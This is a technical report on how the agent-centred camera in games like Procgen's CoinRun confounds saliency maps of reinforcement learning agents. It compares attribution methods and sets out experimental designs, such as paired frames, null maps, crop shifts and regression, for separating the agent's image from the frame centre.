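# How the agent's position and the frame centre confound saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents

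## Game-playing agents, their frames and the maps drawn over them

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts most affect a neural network's output. Researchers developed these maps for image classifiers, which assign labels to photographs, and later applied them to networks that learn to play video games. People often take the maps to show what the game-playing network "looks at". This interpretation is harder to justify when the game's camera follows the network's character, because the character then always appears in the middle of the image.

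In the side-scrolling platform game CoinRun, for example, a small figure starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The camera keeps the figure in the middle of the screen throughout. If a heatmap for a network trained on the game is brightest in the middle of a screen image, there are several possible explanations. The network may rely on the image of the figure, or on something close to it, such as the floor underneath or a saw just ahead. It could also have learned from millions of training images to treat the middle as special. Some of the brightness may even come from the way the network is built or from the formula used to compute the map.

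### From frame to action

In reinforcement learning, a network acts in a game, the game returns a reward or a penalty, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. "Agent" can mean either the trained program or the figure it controls, so in this report "the agent's image" always means the figure on the screen.

CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, the benchmark presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). A program generates every level afresh so that agents cannot rely on memorised routes. At each time step the network receives a frame, a single colour image of the game measuring 64 by 64 pixels. From it the network computes a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a value function, which estimates future reward. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the value is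 close to the probability of reaching it, with a small discount for delay.

Most of these agents use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the frame and repeats this over several layers until a coarse grid of numbers remains. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) has four such layers. Each halves the grid's width and height, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels shrinks to a grid of 5 by 5 cells with 32 numbers in each. These layers treat every position alike, apart from border effects. The next layer has separate weights for each of the 25 cells, so a trained network can handle the centre differently from a corner.

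### The formulas behind the colours

A saliency map gives each part of the input a number, called its attribution, that represents that part's share in the output. Each method defines this share differently. Let $x$ be the frame, $x_i$ the number stored at pixel $i$, and $f(x)$ the output of interest, such as the value.

The oldest method takes the gradient:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

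This measures how fast the output would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. It was the main tool for game-playing agents before 2018. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a coin that raises the value estimate and an enemy that lowers it look the same. The gradient can also vanish at a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and $x$ gets no credit for the rise. Similarly, a nearby coin could appear dark on the map if the value estimate has already reached its maximum.

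Multiplying the gradient by the pixel itself gives gradient times input:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input measures what a pixel contributes to the output if the network is roughly linear, an assumption that *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) makes explicit. It can rank inputs differently from the plain gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment seems more important. But if 1,000 goes into the first and 10 into the second, they contribute 1,050 and 100. Both results are correct, because the gradient gives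 the effect of a small change in each investment, while the product gives the contribution of the amount actually invested. A drawback for images is that a black pixel, stored as zero, always gets an attribution of zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the single gradient with an average over a path. The path starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input meant to contain no information (usually a black image), and runs in a straight line to the frame:

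$$a_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

It measures how much pixel $i$ contributes to the change in output along the path from the baseline to the frame. The attributions satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to exactly $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. In the saturation example above, $x$ now receives the full attribution of 1.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an input to which the model assigns a score near zero. A black image fits that description for many classifiers, but training a value function does not tie the value of a black frame to zero. The attributions therefore sum to the difference between the current frame's value and whatever value the network outputs for black. Black pixels also get no attribution when the baseline is black, because they match it.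 If Procgen's option to replace painted backgrounds with plain black is on, integrated gradients from a black baseline must put all the attribution on the objects, whatever the network has learned.

Perturbation methods skip the calculus. They alter part of the frame, run the network again and record the difference. In the simplest version, occlusion, one sets a pixel or a patch to a constant:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

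Covering part of an image with a patch measures the effect of removing that part while everything else stays. The size of the patch matters a good deal. Ancona and colleagues placed grey squares of different sizes over the same photograph, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A grey square also adds an object with edges to the picture, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that it might make a classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant.

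Their remedy, and the origin of most later perturbation maps for game-playing agents, was to blur instead of cover. For a location $p$ they mix the frame with a blurred copy $A(x)$, using a soft round mask $M_p$ centred on $p$, and then compare the outputs:

$$\tilde{x}_p = x \odot (1 - M_p) + A(x) \odot M_p$$

$$S_\pi(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(x) - \pi_u(\tilde{x}_p)\rVert^2, \qquad S_V(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(x) - V(\tilde{x}_p)\right)^2$$

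Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $V$ is the value, and $\pi_u$ is the policy's raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The saliency score measures how much the output depends on fine detail around $p$. When $p$ lies on the ball in Pong, for example, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain. Greydanus and colleagues computed the saliency score at every fifth pixel and enlarged the resulting map to full size. Their agents had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur changed only the current one.

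The blur mask has a standard deviation of five pixels on a frame 80 pixels wide, so blurring the agent's image usually blurs whatever stands next to it. Blurring a flat patch of colour changes nothing, so if the middle of the frame is empty as far as the blur reaches, the map is dark there no matter how much weight the network gives to that location.

Grad-CAM works on a hidden convolutional layer. Such a layer holds a number of grids $A^k$, each of which records where in the frame one learned pattern occurs, and Grad-CAM adds them up with weights:

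$$L_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The result measures where the patterns occur that, on average over the frame, push the output up. The averaging has a consequence for centred agents. If the network cares about a pattern only when it occurs in the middle, $w_k$ spreads that preference over the whole grid, and what makes a cell of the map bright is mainly strong activity in the cell. The maps are also coarse. On the last layer of the network described above, one cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

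Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and passes it backwards. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

with $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. It measures each pixel's share of the output under that rule of division, and in its basic form it preserves the total from layer to layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, a common version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input. When those two maps agree, then, the second adds no evidence. Other versions behave differently. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule for the first layer that divides relevance by the squared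 weights and ignores the pixel values, so that even black pixels can receive some.

Beylier and colleagues compared four saliency methods on Pong, training 50 agents on each of three versions of the game and measuring how much of each map fell on the balls, paddles and score displays. The gradient, the blur method and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the frame) all put more than 60% on the background. LRP put the largest share on the objects, which they count in its favour. That conclusion seems hasty, because the objects cover so few pixels that faint noise over the large background adds up to a large sum, and because a method could highlight the objects even if the network didn't rely on them. Their main comparisons, such as which of two balls got more attribution, came out the same way with all four methods, which is more reassuring.

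### One map concerns one output

An agent's network has several outputs, and each has its own saliency map. The policy and value maps of the same frame may look very different. For example, if the agent must pass a saw whatever it does next, the saw can lower the value without changing which action is best. The exact position of a ledge may determine whether the agent jumps now or one step later, but hardly affect the expected reward.

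Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient for the policy were generally very different from those for the value. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, their trained agent's policy map highlighted the ball and the paddle, while its value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent was about to tunnel through the bricks. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), which compares an agent with a built-in attention mechanism to an ordinary one, also draws separate maps for policy and value. It reports that the ordinary agent's policy map concentrated on the area immediately in front of the player and on the score.

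*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers saliency maps for the Q function, which estimates the future reward for one action, and for the advantage, which is that estimate minus the value of the situation as a whole. Beylier and colleagues compute their gradient and blur maps for the last hidden layer. In two of the four algorithms they study, the policy and value share that layer, so the maps for those algorithms cannot separate what affects the policy from what affects the value.

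"The policy" can mean either the raw action scores or the probabilities computed from them. The blur score of Greydanus and colleagues uses the raw scores, because these gave sharper maps. If blurring part of the frame raises the raw scores of all actions by the same amount, the map shows a bright spot there even though the probabilities don't change.

Value maps are now used in training as well as diagnosis. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of the value with respect to the frame, keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest to steer what the network learns to represent. If the centre of the map is bright for reasons that have little to do with the objects there, a procedure like this will still keep the central pixels.

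### Where the camera puts the agent

In a fixed view, the frame shows the whole scene and the agent moves within it. Most Atari games work this way. In Pong, the agent's paddle moves up and down near the right edge, so when Greydanus and colleagues found a saliency map concentrated on the paddle, there was no reason to think the centre of the frame explained it. The standard form of Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese, also shows the full level.

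CoinRun has an agent-centred view, in which the camera scrolls with the agent and keeps it in the middle of the frame. The view is a design choice and can vary within one game. Cobbe and colleagues describe harder variants of Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist that test memory by showing only a small patch around the agent. Procgen's code also has a setting that selects between a camera that follows the agent and a display of the full level.

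First-person games differ from both, since the frame shows what the character would see and the character's body is mostly absent. The centre of the frame is the aiming point. In Minecraft, a player has to point it at a tree trunk to chop the tree. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters that learned first from videos of human play. They found that gradient maps highlight the tree while the agent chops it. Chopping requires the tree to be at the aiming point, so the object and the location coincide here too.

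An experiment in the shooting game Doom gives a rough measure of how much an agent relies on the centre of the frame. Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, gave an agent two inputs, the whole frame at low resolution and the centre of the frame at high resolution, and then blacked out one or the other. On a scale where 0% is an untrained agent and 100% is the trained agent with both views, the agent scored 60.6% without the centre view when its task was to shoot a monster and 72.8% when its task was to gather medical kits. Without the whole-frame view, it scored 41.7% and 20.0%. The high-resolution centre view evidently matters more when the agent has to aim. However, these figures understate how much the centre of the frame matters, because the low-resolution view also includes it.

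### Rival explanations of a bright centre

A confound is a second cause that occurs with the one a researcher has in mind, so that the same observation fits both. In an agent-centred view, the camera creates a confound by keeping the agent at the centre of the frame. At least five things can brighten the middle of the saliency map, and more than one can do so at once.

Most people interpret a bright patch over the agent as a response to the agent's image. The network may use the figure's pose, for example to tell whether it is in mid-air or about to land. Attribution of this kind is object-driven, meaning that if one drew the figure elsewhere in the frame, the patch would move with it.

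An object may receive more attribution as it gets closer to the agent, because a chasm one step ahead matters more for the next action than one at the edge of the screen. The policy map with its focus just in front of the player is plausibly an example of this proximity effect. When the camera centres the agent, being close to the agent is the same as being close to the middle of the frame.

The network may also have learned to give weight to the location itself. Games often reserve a place on the screen for a particular kind of information. The original CoinRun painted the agent's velocity onto the frame, Heist displays the keys the player holds in the top right corner, and Plunder marks the colour of the enemy ships in the bottom left. A network benefits from processing those places differently from the rest of the frame. The middle of a CoinRun frame is just as predictable, so the network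 could treat a patch of floor there as "standing on the ground" without using the agent's figure. A signal is centre-driven if it stays in the middle whatever is drawn there.

The saliency map of an untrained network might be brighter in the middle simply because of the network's architecture. Filters that slide over a frame can cover an interior pixel from more positions than a border pixel, which gives the interior pixel more routes to the output.

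Finally, the brightness may be an artefact of the method. Gradient times input favours pixels with large stored values, and blurring changes a detailed figure more than a plain sky. Attribution methods can disagree even on a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. When the input moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish errors in the network, errors in the attribution method and side effects of altering the input, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions over the frame, but it does not determine whether the share in the middle is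 due to the figure or to its position.

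## Why ordinary frames cannot separate agent from centre, and which comparisons can

Researchers usually make saliency maps for one trained agent on a few frames and interpret them by eye, as Beylier and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. In an agent-centred game, averaging the maps over thousands of frames gives a smoother map but still doesn't separate the agent's image from the middle of the frame.

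### A sum that more frames cannot split

Suppose that only two things brighten the middle of the map. The agent's image adds an amount $a$ wherever it appears, and the central location adds an amount $c$ whatever is drawn there. The attribution in a small patch at position $p$ of frame $t$ is then

$$R_t(p) = b + a\,A_t(p) + c\,C(p) + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ is the background level, $A_t(p)$ is 1 if the patch contains the agent's image and 0 otherwise, and $C(p)$ is 1 if the patch is at the centre and 0 otherwise. If the camera never lets the agent leave the centre, $A_t(p)$ equals $C(p)$ for every patch of every frame, and the equation becomes

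$$R_t(p) = b + (a + c)\,C(p) + \text{noise}$$

The frames determine the sum $a + c$ but not how it divides between $a$ and $c$. If the sum is 11, then $a = 11$ and $c = 0$ fit every frame exactly as well as $a = 0$ and $c = 11$. More frames of the same kind make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they can't separate $a$ from $c$. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Frames also vary in other ways that help a little. The figure jumps and lands while staying in the same place on the screen. If the central saliency reading is 12 when the figure is in mid-air and 10 when it stands, the difference of 2 can't come from the location alone, though it could come from the floor no longer being under the figure's feet. The remaining 10 units could still come from either the figure or the location.

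*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proves that a similar problem exists for image classifiers. The task is to find an object's pixels when the training labels only name the object in each image. A natural approach scores each patch by the probability that an image containing such a patch shows, say, a duck. But if water is a better sign of a duck photo than a duck's feet are, the water scores higher than the feet. No threshold then separates the duck from its background, even when all the probabilities are known exactly. The paper suggests changing the data by adding duck photos with visible feet and photos of water without ducks. For a game, the equivalent is adding frames with the agent away from the centre and frames with something else in the centre.

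The agent's performance can't separate the two either, because two networks can give identical outputs on every centred frame and still respond differently when the agent is off-centre. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares attribution maps across networks that model people's judgments of whether images are authentic. With MPM, one of the attribution methods it tests, different architectures' maps for the same image had correlations near zero on average, except for one pair of closely related networks, which had a correlation of 0.35. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, since MPM assigns values pixel by pixel and smooths them little. Still, measuring how much one network's saliency depends on the agent and how much on the centre gives only weak evidence about another network.

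### The same object, worth 10 or 2

Even a perfect measurement of the centre's weight can give the wrong idea about objects. Take a value function that depends on only two pixels:

$$V(x) = 5\,x_{\text{centre}} + 1\,x_{\text{corner}}$$

Under gradient times input, an object of brightness 2 on a black frame scores $5 \times 2 = 10$ in the centre and $1 \times 2 = 2$ in the corner. Both scores are correct, because erasing the object lowers the value by 10 in the centre and by 2 in the corner.

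If the agent's figure is always in the centre, a key display is always in the corner, and both have brightness 2, the map makes the figure look five times as important as the keys. But this network cannot distinguish a figure from a key, and would respond just as strongly to a key in the centre. The map can therefore correctly show that the network is more sensitive to the centre and still mislead readers about the importance of the objects.

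The example also shows that the centre's extra weight appears differently depending on the method. The plain gradient is 5 at the centre and 1 at the corner even if the frame is completely black, so the difference is due only to the centre. Gradient times input is zero everywhere on a black frame and reflects the centre's extra weight only once something is drawn there.

Large networks can behave like this too. CLIP is a family of networks trained to match images with captions, and *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) breaks down CLIP's internal summary of an image into named concepts. For a photograph with a dog in the centre, "dog" was the third strongest concept, after "table" and "desk". When the dog was off-centre, the dog-related concepts disappeared. A saliency map that did not highlight the off-centre dog would therefore describe the network accurately, but it would be a mistake to conclude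 from it that CLIP cannot recognise dogs.

### Four readings instead of two

An experimenter can break the link between agent and centre by making frames that never occur in play. The simplest design varies two things independently: whether a patch contains the agent's image, and whether the patch is central. Here are some illustrative readings of the total attribution in the patch:

| | Patch away from the centre | Patch at the centre |
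|---|---|---|
| Agent absent | 1 | 6 |
| Agent present | 4 | 12 |

Ordinary play in an agent-centred view supplies only the 1 and the 12, and so only the difference of 11. The other two readings divide it up. Away from the centre, the agent's image raises the reading from 1 to 4, an effect of 3. Without the agent, moving to the centre raises it from 1 to 6, an effect of 5. If the two effects simply added up, the agent at the centre would give $1 + 3 + 5 = 9$. The actual reading is 12, and the extra 3 is the interaction:

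$$12 - 4 - 6 + 1 = 3$$

The agent's image therefore adds 3 away from the centre but $12 - 6 = 6$ at the centre. Which of these is "the agent's share" depends on the question. The 6 is the saliency that would be lost if the image were removed from the centre, where it usually appears, and the 3 is the saliency the image adds when it is somewhere else. Splitting the interaction evenly, as the cost-sharing method does with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, gives 4.5 to the agent and 6.5 to the centre. The even split is only a convention, so it seems better to report all four readings.

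Whether the centre strengthens the agent's effect also depends on the scale. The agent adds 3 to the reading away from the centre and 6 at the centre, so the effect grows when measured as a difference, but it shrinks when measured as a ratio, from 4 to 2. The scale also matters when correcting a map for the centre, because subtraction suits a centre that adds a fixed amount and division suits one that multiplies. In the two-pixel example the centre multiplies, so dividing each reading by its location's weight gives the object's brightness in both places ($10/5 = 2/1 = 2$). In the table, neither correction would be exact, because the reading for the agent at the centre is 12, while pure addition predicts $4 + 6 - 1 = 9$ and pure multiplication predicts $4 \times 6 / 1 = 24$.

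Two frames can fill the table, one with the agent in the centre and one with the agent in a corner, if the experimenter measures the attribution to both patches in each frame. This assumes that the agent's presence in one patch doesn't affect the attribution elsewhere. Integrated gradients can violate this assumption because its attributions have to sum to a fixed total. If the value is already close to its maximum, a gain in the agent's patch may come with a loss in another. The experimenter can check the assumption with a third frame that has no agent, which gives both "agent absent" readings directly.

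The table does not include the proximity effect, which the experimenter can separate from closeness to the centre only by first moving the agent. With the agent in a corner, the experimenter can put the saw either next to the agent or in the middle of the frame. Higher attribution for the saw next to the agent suggests a proximity effect, while higher attribution in the middle of the frame suggests weight on that location.

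### Differences between paired frames

The most direct method uses paired frames. One saves the state of the game, draws the frame, removes or moves a single object, and draws the frame again. Then one computes the same map of the same output for both frames and subtracts:

$$D(p) = a_p(x_{\text{with}}) - a_p(x_{\text{without}})$$

The documentation of *Procgen Benchmark* describes several features that make this practical. Users can choose black backgrounds, save and reload the exact state of a game, and replace the artwork with single-colour rectangles. No listed option hides the agent, so the experimenter has to edit the game's source code or paint over the agent in the image.

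The method assumes that the edit changes nothing else and that the network processes the edited frame in its usual way. The second assumption is doubtful when the edit removes the agent's own image. A network trained on CoinRun has never received a frame without a figure in the middle, so the reading may reflect the off-distribution input as well as the loss of the figure. A simple precaution is to check whether the network still responds normally to other things in the edited frame, for example whether the value still drops when a saw appears. Erasing the figure gives only the 6 in the table, and getting the 3 requires drawing it somewhere else.

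Subtracting one saliency map from another pixel by pixel can also mislead, because gradients can shift to neighbouring positions. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, analyses what happens to gradients when noise disturbs a convolutional network's input. Many such networks use max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back only to that value's position. If the noise makes a neighbouring position the largest, the gradient moves there. Removing an object can also change which position has the largest value. The difference map would then show a positive spot beside a negative one, though the total attribution in the area has hardly changed. Summing each map over a patch before subtracting avoids most of this problem.

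Maps that discard the sign of attributions can hide a change completely. If an object's attribution goes from −3 to +3, its absolute value stays at 3, so the difference between the maps is zero there. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) subtracted a map for "non-elephant" from a map for "elephant" to find what distinguishes an elephant from everything else in a photograph. When the maps used gradient magnitudes, the result was blank because the two gradients differ only in sign.

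The difference in output, $V(x_{\text{with}}) - V(x_{\text{without}})$, is worth recording alongside the maps because it measures the object's effect on the value at that position without depending on any attribution formula. If the agent's image is strongly highlighted in the difference map but removing it hardly changes any of the outputs, the map is the first thing to doubt.

### Subtracting a null map

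A null map is made with the same method and settings as the ordinary map, but with the signal of interest absent, and is then subtracted from the ordinary map. The kind of null map determines what the subtraction removes. A null map from an untrained copy of the network contains the effects of the architecture and the saliency formula, but nothing learned. A null map from the trained network on an empty frame also includes any weight the network has learned to put on the centre.

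Both versions rely on the unwanted signal adding to the wanted one, which it doesn't do in the two-pixel example. Under gradient times input, the null map of a black frame is zero everywhere, so subtracting it leaves the 10 and the 2 unchanged. With a background of brightness 1, the null map is 5 at the centre and 1 in the corner. Subtracting it leaves 5 and 1, so the same object still looks five times as important in the centre.

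An untrained network can also differ from a trained one in ways that have little to do with what either has learned about the game. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares trained and untrained convolutional networks with scans of human brains, points to one such difference. Its networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using averages collected during training. An untrained network has no such averages, so its normalisation layers leave the activity unchanged. One could run game frames through the untrained network first to give it averages of its own.

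The study's main result also depended on image size. The untrained network matched scans of an early visual area of the brain better than the trained one did on images 224 pixels wide, but the two did not differ at 32 pixels, the size used in training. Anyone making null maps for a Procgen agent should therefore keep to frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The next section looks at the evidence on how much centre bias untrained networks have.

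The null map has to come from the same attribution method as the map it corrects, because methods differ in which positions they favour. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) shows this for language models on artificial datasets. It counts how often each method gives the top score to each word and to each position in the sentence, and finds that different methods favour different words and positions. The preferences found for text may not carry over to images, but a null map made with the gradient is still a poor correction for a map made with LRP.

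Instead of measuring a null map, one can draw one. A common choice is a round blob in the middle of the image, as in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022):

$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(i - \frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(j - \frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the image's width in pixels, 224 in that study, and $\sigma$ sets the blob's width. The study uses $\sigma = M/4$ and notes that other values give different scores. Such a blob is useful as a baseline to beat, but subtracting it is arbitrary, because a wider or taller blob can remove as much of the centre as one likes.

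Always pointing at the centre of an image can be a hard baseline to beat. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the brightest point of a classifier's attribution map falls on the object the map is supposed to explain. On the PASCAL VOC07 photographs, pointing at the centre succeeded 69.5% of the time. For one network, LRP succeeded 68.1% of the time and the gradient 78.6%. Without this baseline, 68.1% would look like decent evidence that LRP finds objects. On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, pointing at the centre succeeded only 27.7% of the time, and LRP reached 32.5% with the same network. The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on the images, and in an agent-centred game pointing at the centre would find the agent every time.

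### Rescaling and baselines

Because raw scores differ greatly from image to image, heatmap software often divides each map by its own maximum, so that the brightest point always gets the same colour. Choe and colleagues describe this as common practice, along with a variant that also shifts the minimum to zero. Rescaling doesn't move the brightest spot in a map, but it distorts the result of subtracting one map from another.

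The readings in the table show that dividing each map by its own maximum before subtracting can hide the agent's effect and create a spurious one elsewhere. With the agent in the centre, the map is 12 at the centre and 1 in a corner. With the agent removed, it is 6 and 1. The raw difference is 6 at the centre and 0 in the corner, which is correct. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives 1 and 0.08 with the agent, and 1 and 0.17 without it. The difference is then 0 at the centre and about −0.08 in the corner, even though the raw value in the corner did not change.

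Two maps from the same network are easy to compare by subtracting the raw maps and using a single colour scale for all the pictures. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is harder, because the untrained network's outputs may be a hundred times smaller or larger. The raw difference is then meaningless, and any common scale is an arbitrary choice. In that case I would instead compare the maps' shapes, for example by the share of total absolute attribution that falls in the central ninth of the frame.

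Zhang and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter on the harder photographs in VOC07, where the object is small and other kinds of object are present. Their method succeeded on 60.4% of these photographs without subtraction, and on 72.3% when they subtracted the "non-elephant" signal inside the network with their normalisation in place. Computing two separate maps, scaling each to the same total and then subtracting gave 58.1%, slightly worse than not subtracting. Subtracting inside the network without the normalisation gave 41.6%, about the same as pointing at the middle of the image (42.6%).

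The baseline of integrated gradients needs just as much care. For the two-pixel value function, a pixel's attribution is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the baseline's. With a black baseline, an object of brightness 2 in the centre gets $5 \times (2 - 0) = 10$ and an empty black centre gets 0. With a grey baseline of brightness 1, the object gets 5 and the empty centre gets $5 \times (0 - 1) = -5$. If the baseline is as bright as the object, the object gets 0 and the empty centre gets −10. Depending on the baseline, a black frame can therefore have a blank null map or one with a strong central spot for the same network, so the experimenter must use one baseline throughout.

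Using an average of many frames as the baseline makes the agent look unimportant in an agent-centred game, whatever the network has learned. The average frame contains a slightly blurred figure of the agent in the middle, so it nearly cancels the agent's image in every frame. In a fixed view, the average spreads the figure thinly over the whole scene and the cancellation is weak, so the same agent's image would look more important simply because of the baseline. An average frame does look more natural than a black one, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) mentions a mean baseline as one option for its maps, which show where in an image a network detects a concept.

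In *Probing the Probes*, the score for a concept includes a constant term that belongs to no part of the image and can be large enough to give the whole map one sign. The study spreads this term over all positions so that the map adds up to the full score. This is a reasonable convention, but it means that some of the attribution at every position, including the centre, is unrelated to what is there.

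For paired frames, one can instead use the frame without the agent as the baseline for the frame with the agent. The attributions then sum to the difference in output between the two. However, the map can highlight only the places where the frames differ, which here means the agent's figure, just as a black baseline gives no attribution to a black background. The map is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the rest of the centre. The sum of the attributions is still informative, and one can compare it with the sum for the same figure in another place.

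### Moving the crop or the camera

Another approach leaves the scene intact and moves the window through which the network receives it. One draws a larger picture of the scene, cuts out a frame in which the agent is $d$ pixels from the middle, computes the map and repeats this for several values of $d$. If one part of the map, $g$, travels with the scene and another part, $h$, stays with the frame, then

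$$S_d(p) = g(p - d) + h(p)$$

In ordinary play $d$ is always zero, so the maps give only the sum $g + h$. Subtracting the maps for two different shifts cancels $h$ and leaves only differences within $g$. With a single shift of 8 pixels, any pattern in $g$ that repeats every 8 pixels cancels too, but several shifts of different sizes determine $g$ up to a constant. In practice one can start by tracking the bright spot. When the crop moves by 16 pixels, an object-driven spot moves the same distance and a centre-driven one stays put. A mixture of the two gives a pair of spots or, if the map is blurry, one wide spot that moves only part of the way.

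The shift has to be large enough to show up in the map. If each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 16 by 16 pixels, moving the agent by 5 pixels may leave it in the same cell, and a spot caused by the agent would look fixed.

Shifting the crop moves everything together, so the agent keeps the same floor and nearby saws around it. The resulting frames are more natural than ones with an erased figure, but the method can't separate the agent's image from its surroundings, so $g$ includes the proximity effect. Separating the two requires paired frames.

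Shifting the crop also changes what is visible at the edges of the frame. New scenery enters on one side and some leaves on the other, and a coin that comes into view may be enough to change the value. The distance from the figure to the border changes too. Convolutional networks usually pad the border with zeros, and *Probing the Probes* cites earlier work showing that this padding lets a network encode absolute position. Even layers that apply the same filters everywhere may therefore respond differently to the shifted figure, so the assumption that $g$ keeps its shape holds only approximately.

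Procgen's *center_agent* setting can also switch the camera to show the full level, though it is documented with the warning "Override at your own risk." Fitting a large level into 64 by 64 pixels makes every object smaller, so the agent's figure changes in size as well as position. A network trained with a camera that follows the agent may not recognise the resulting frames. Training a new agent with a wandering camera would make off-centre frames familiar, but that agent would have much less reason to put special weight on the centre, so its maps would provide little evidence about the original agent.

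### Regression on objects and positions

Regression needs no altered frames. One collects readings from many patches in many frames, records what each patch contains and where it is, and fits an equation such as

$$R_t(p) = b + \sum_k \beta_k\, O_{k,t}(p) + f(\text{distance of } p \text{ from the centre}) + \text{noise}$$

where $O_{k,t}(p)$ is 1 if the patch contains an object of type $k$, such as a saw or an enemy, and $f$ is a flexible curve. The coefficient $\beta_k$ then estimates how much attribution an object of that type gets beyond what is usual at its distance from the centre.

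The curve can be modelled on one used for human gaze. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) describes people's tendency to look at the centre of an image with a piecewise linear function of distance from the centre, with values fitted at 12 points. The function can also weight vertical and horizontal distance differently, which would suit a platform game, where the floor runs across the frame. It multiplies the prediction from the image's content, so the equivalent in the equation above is to fit the logarithm of the reading, which works only if the readings are positive.

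This can work for saws and enemies in ordinary play, because they appear at many distances from the centre. It requires enough overlap between the positions of each type of object and those of other things. The coin in CoinRun is a difficult case because it appears only in the right half of the frame, usually together with the other features of the level's end.

For the agent's own image there is no overlap, so regression cannot solve the identification problem. Adding distance from the agent as a variable doesn't help, since in an agent-centred view it is the same as distance from the centre. Software may still return an answer. Ridge regression, a common variant, penalises large coefficients. If the coefficients of two identical variables must sum to 11, it sets each to 5.5, because that minimises the sum of their squares. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that agent and centre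 matter equally.

### How eye-tracking research deals with the centre

People who study human gaze have had a similar problem for decades. In their field, a saliency map is a prediction of where people will look in an image, not an attribution, and researchers test it against recorded eye positions. People tend to look at the middle of pictures, and the causes overlap in much the same way. Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, list viewing strategy, the eyes' starting position and a bias in eye movements, and suspect that the main reason is that photographers put interesting things in the middle. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) makes the same point about video, where the person filming tries to keep the important objects near the middle of the frame. CoinRun's camera follows the agent and so always keeps it in the middle.

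As a result, a plain blob in the centre can outperform carefully designed models on most measures. One standard response is to score every model against a centre-only baseline. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, build theirs for each image from the places where people looked in all the other images. They then compute the information gain, the average improvement in log-probability at the places where people really looked:

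$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 \hat{p}(x_i \mid I_i) - \log_2 p_{\text{centre}}(x_i)\right]$$

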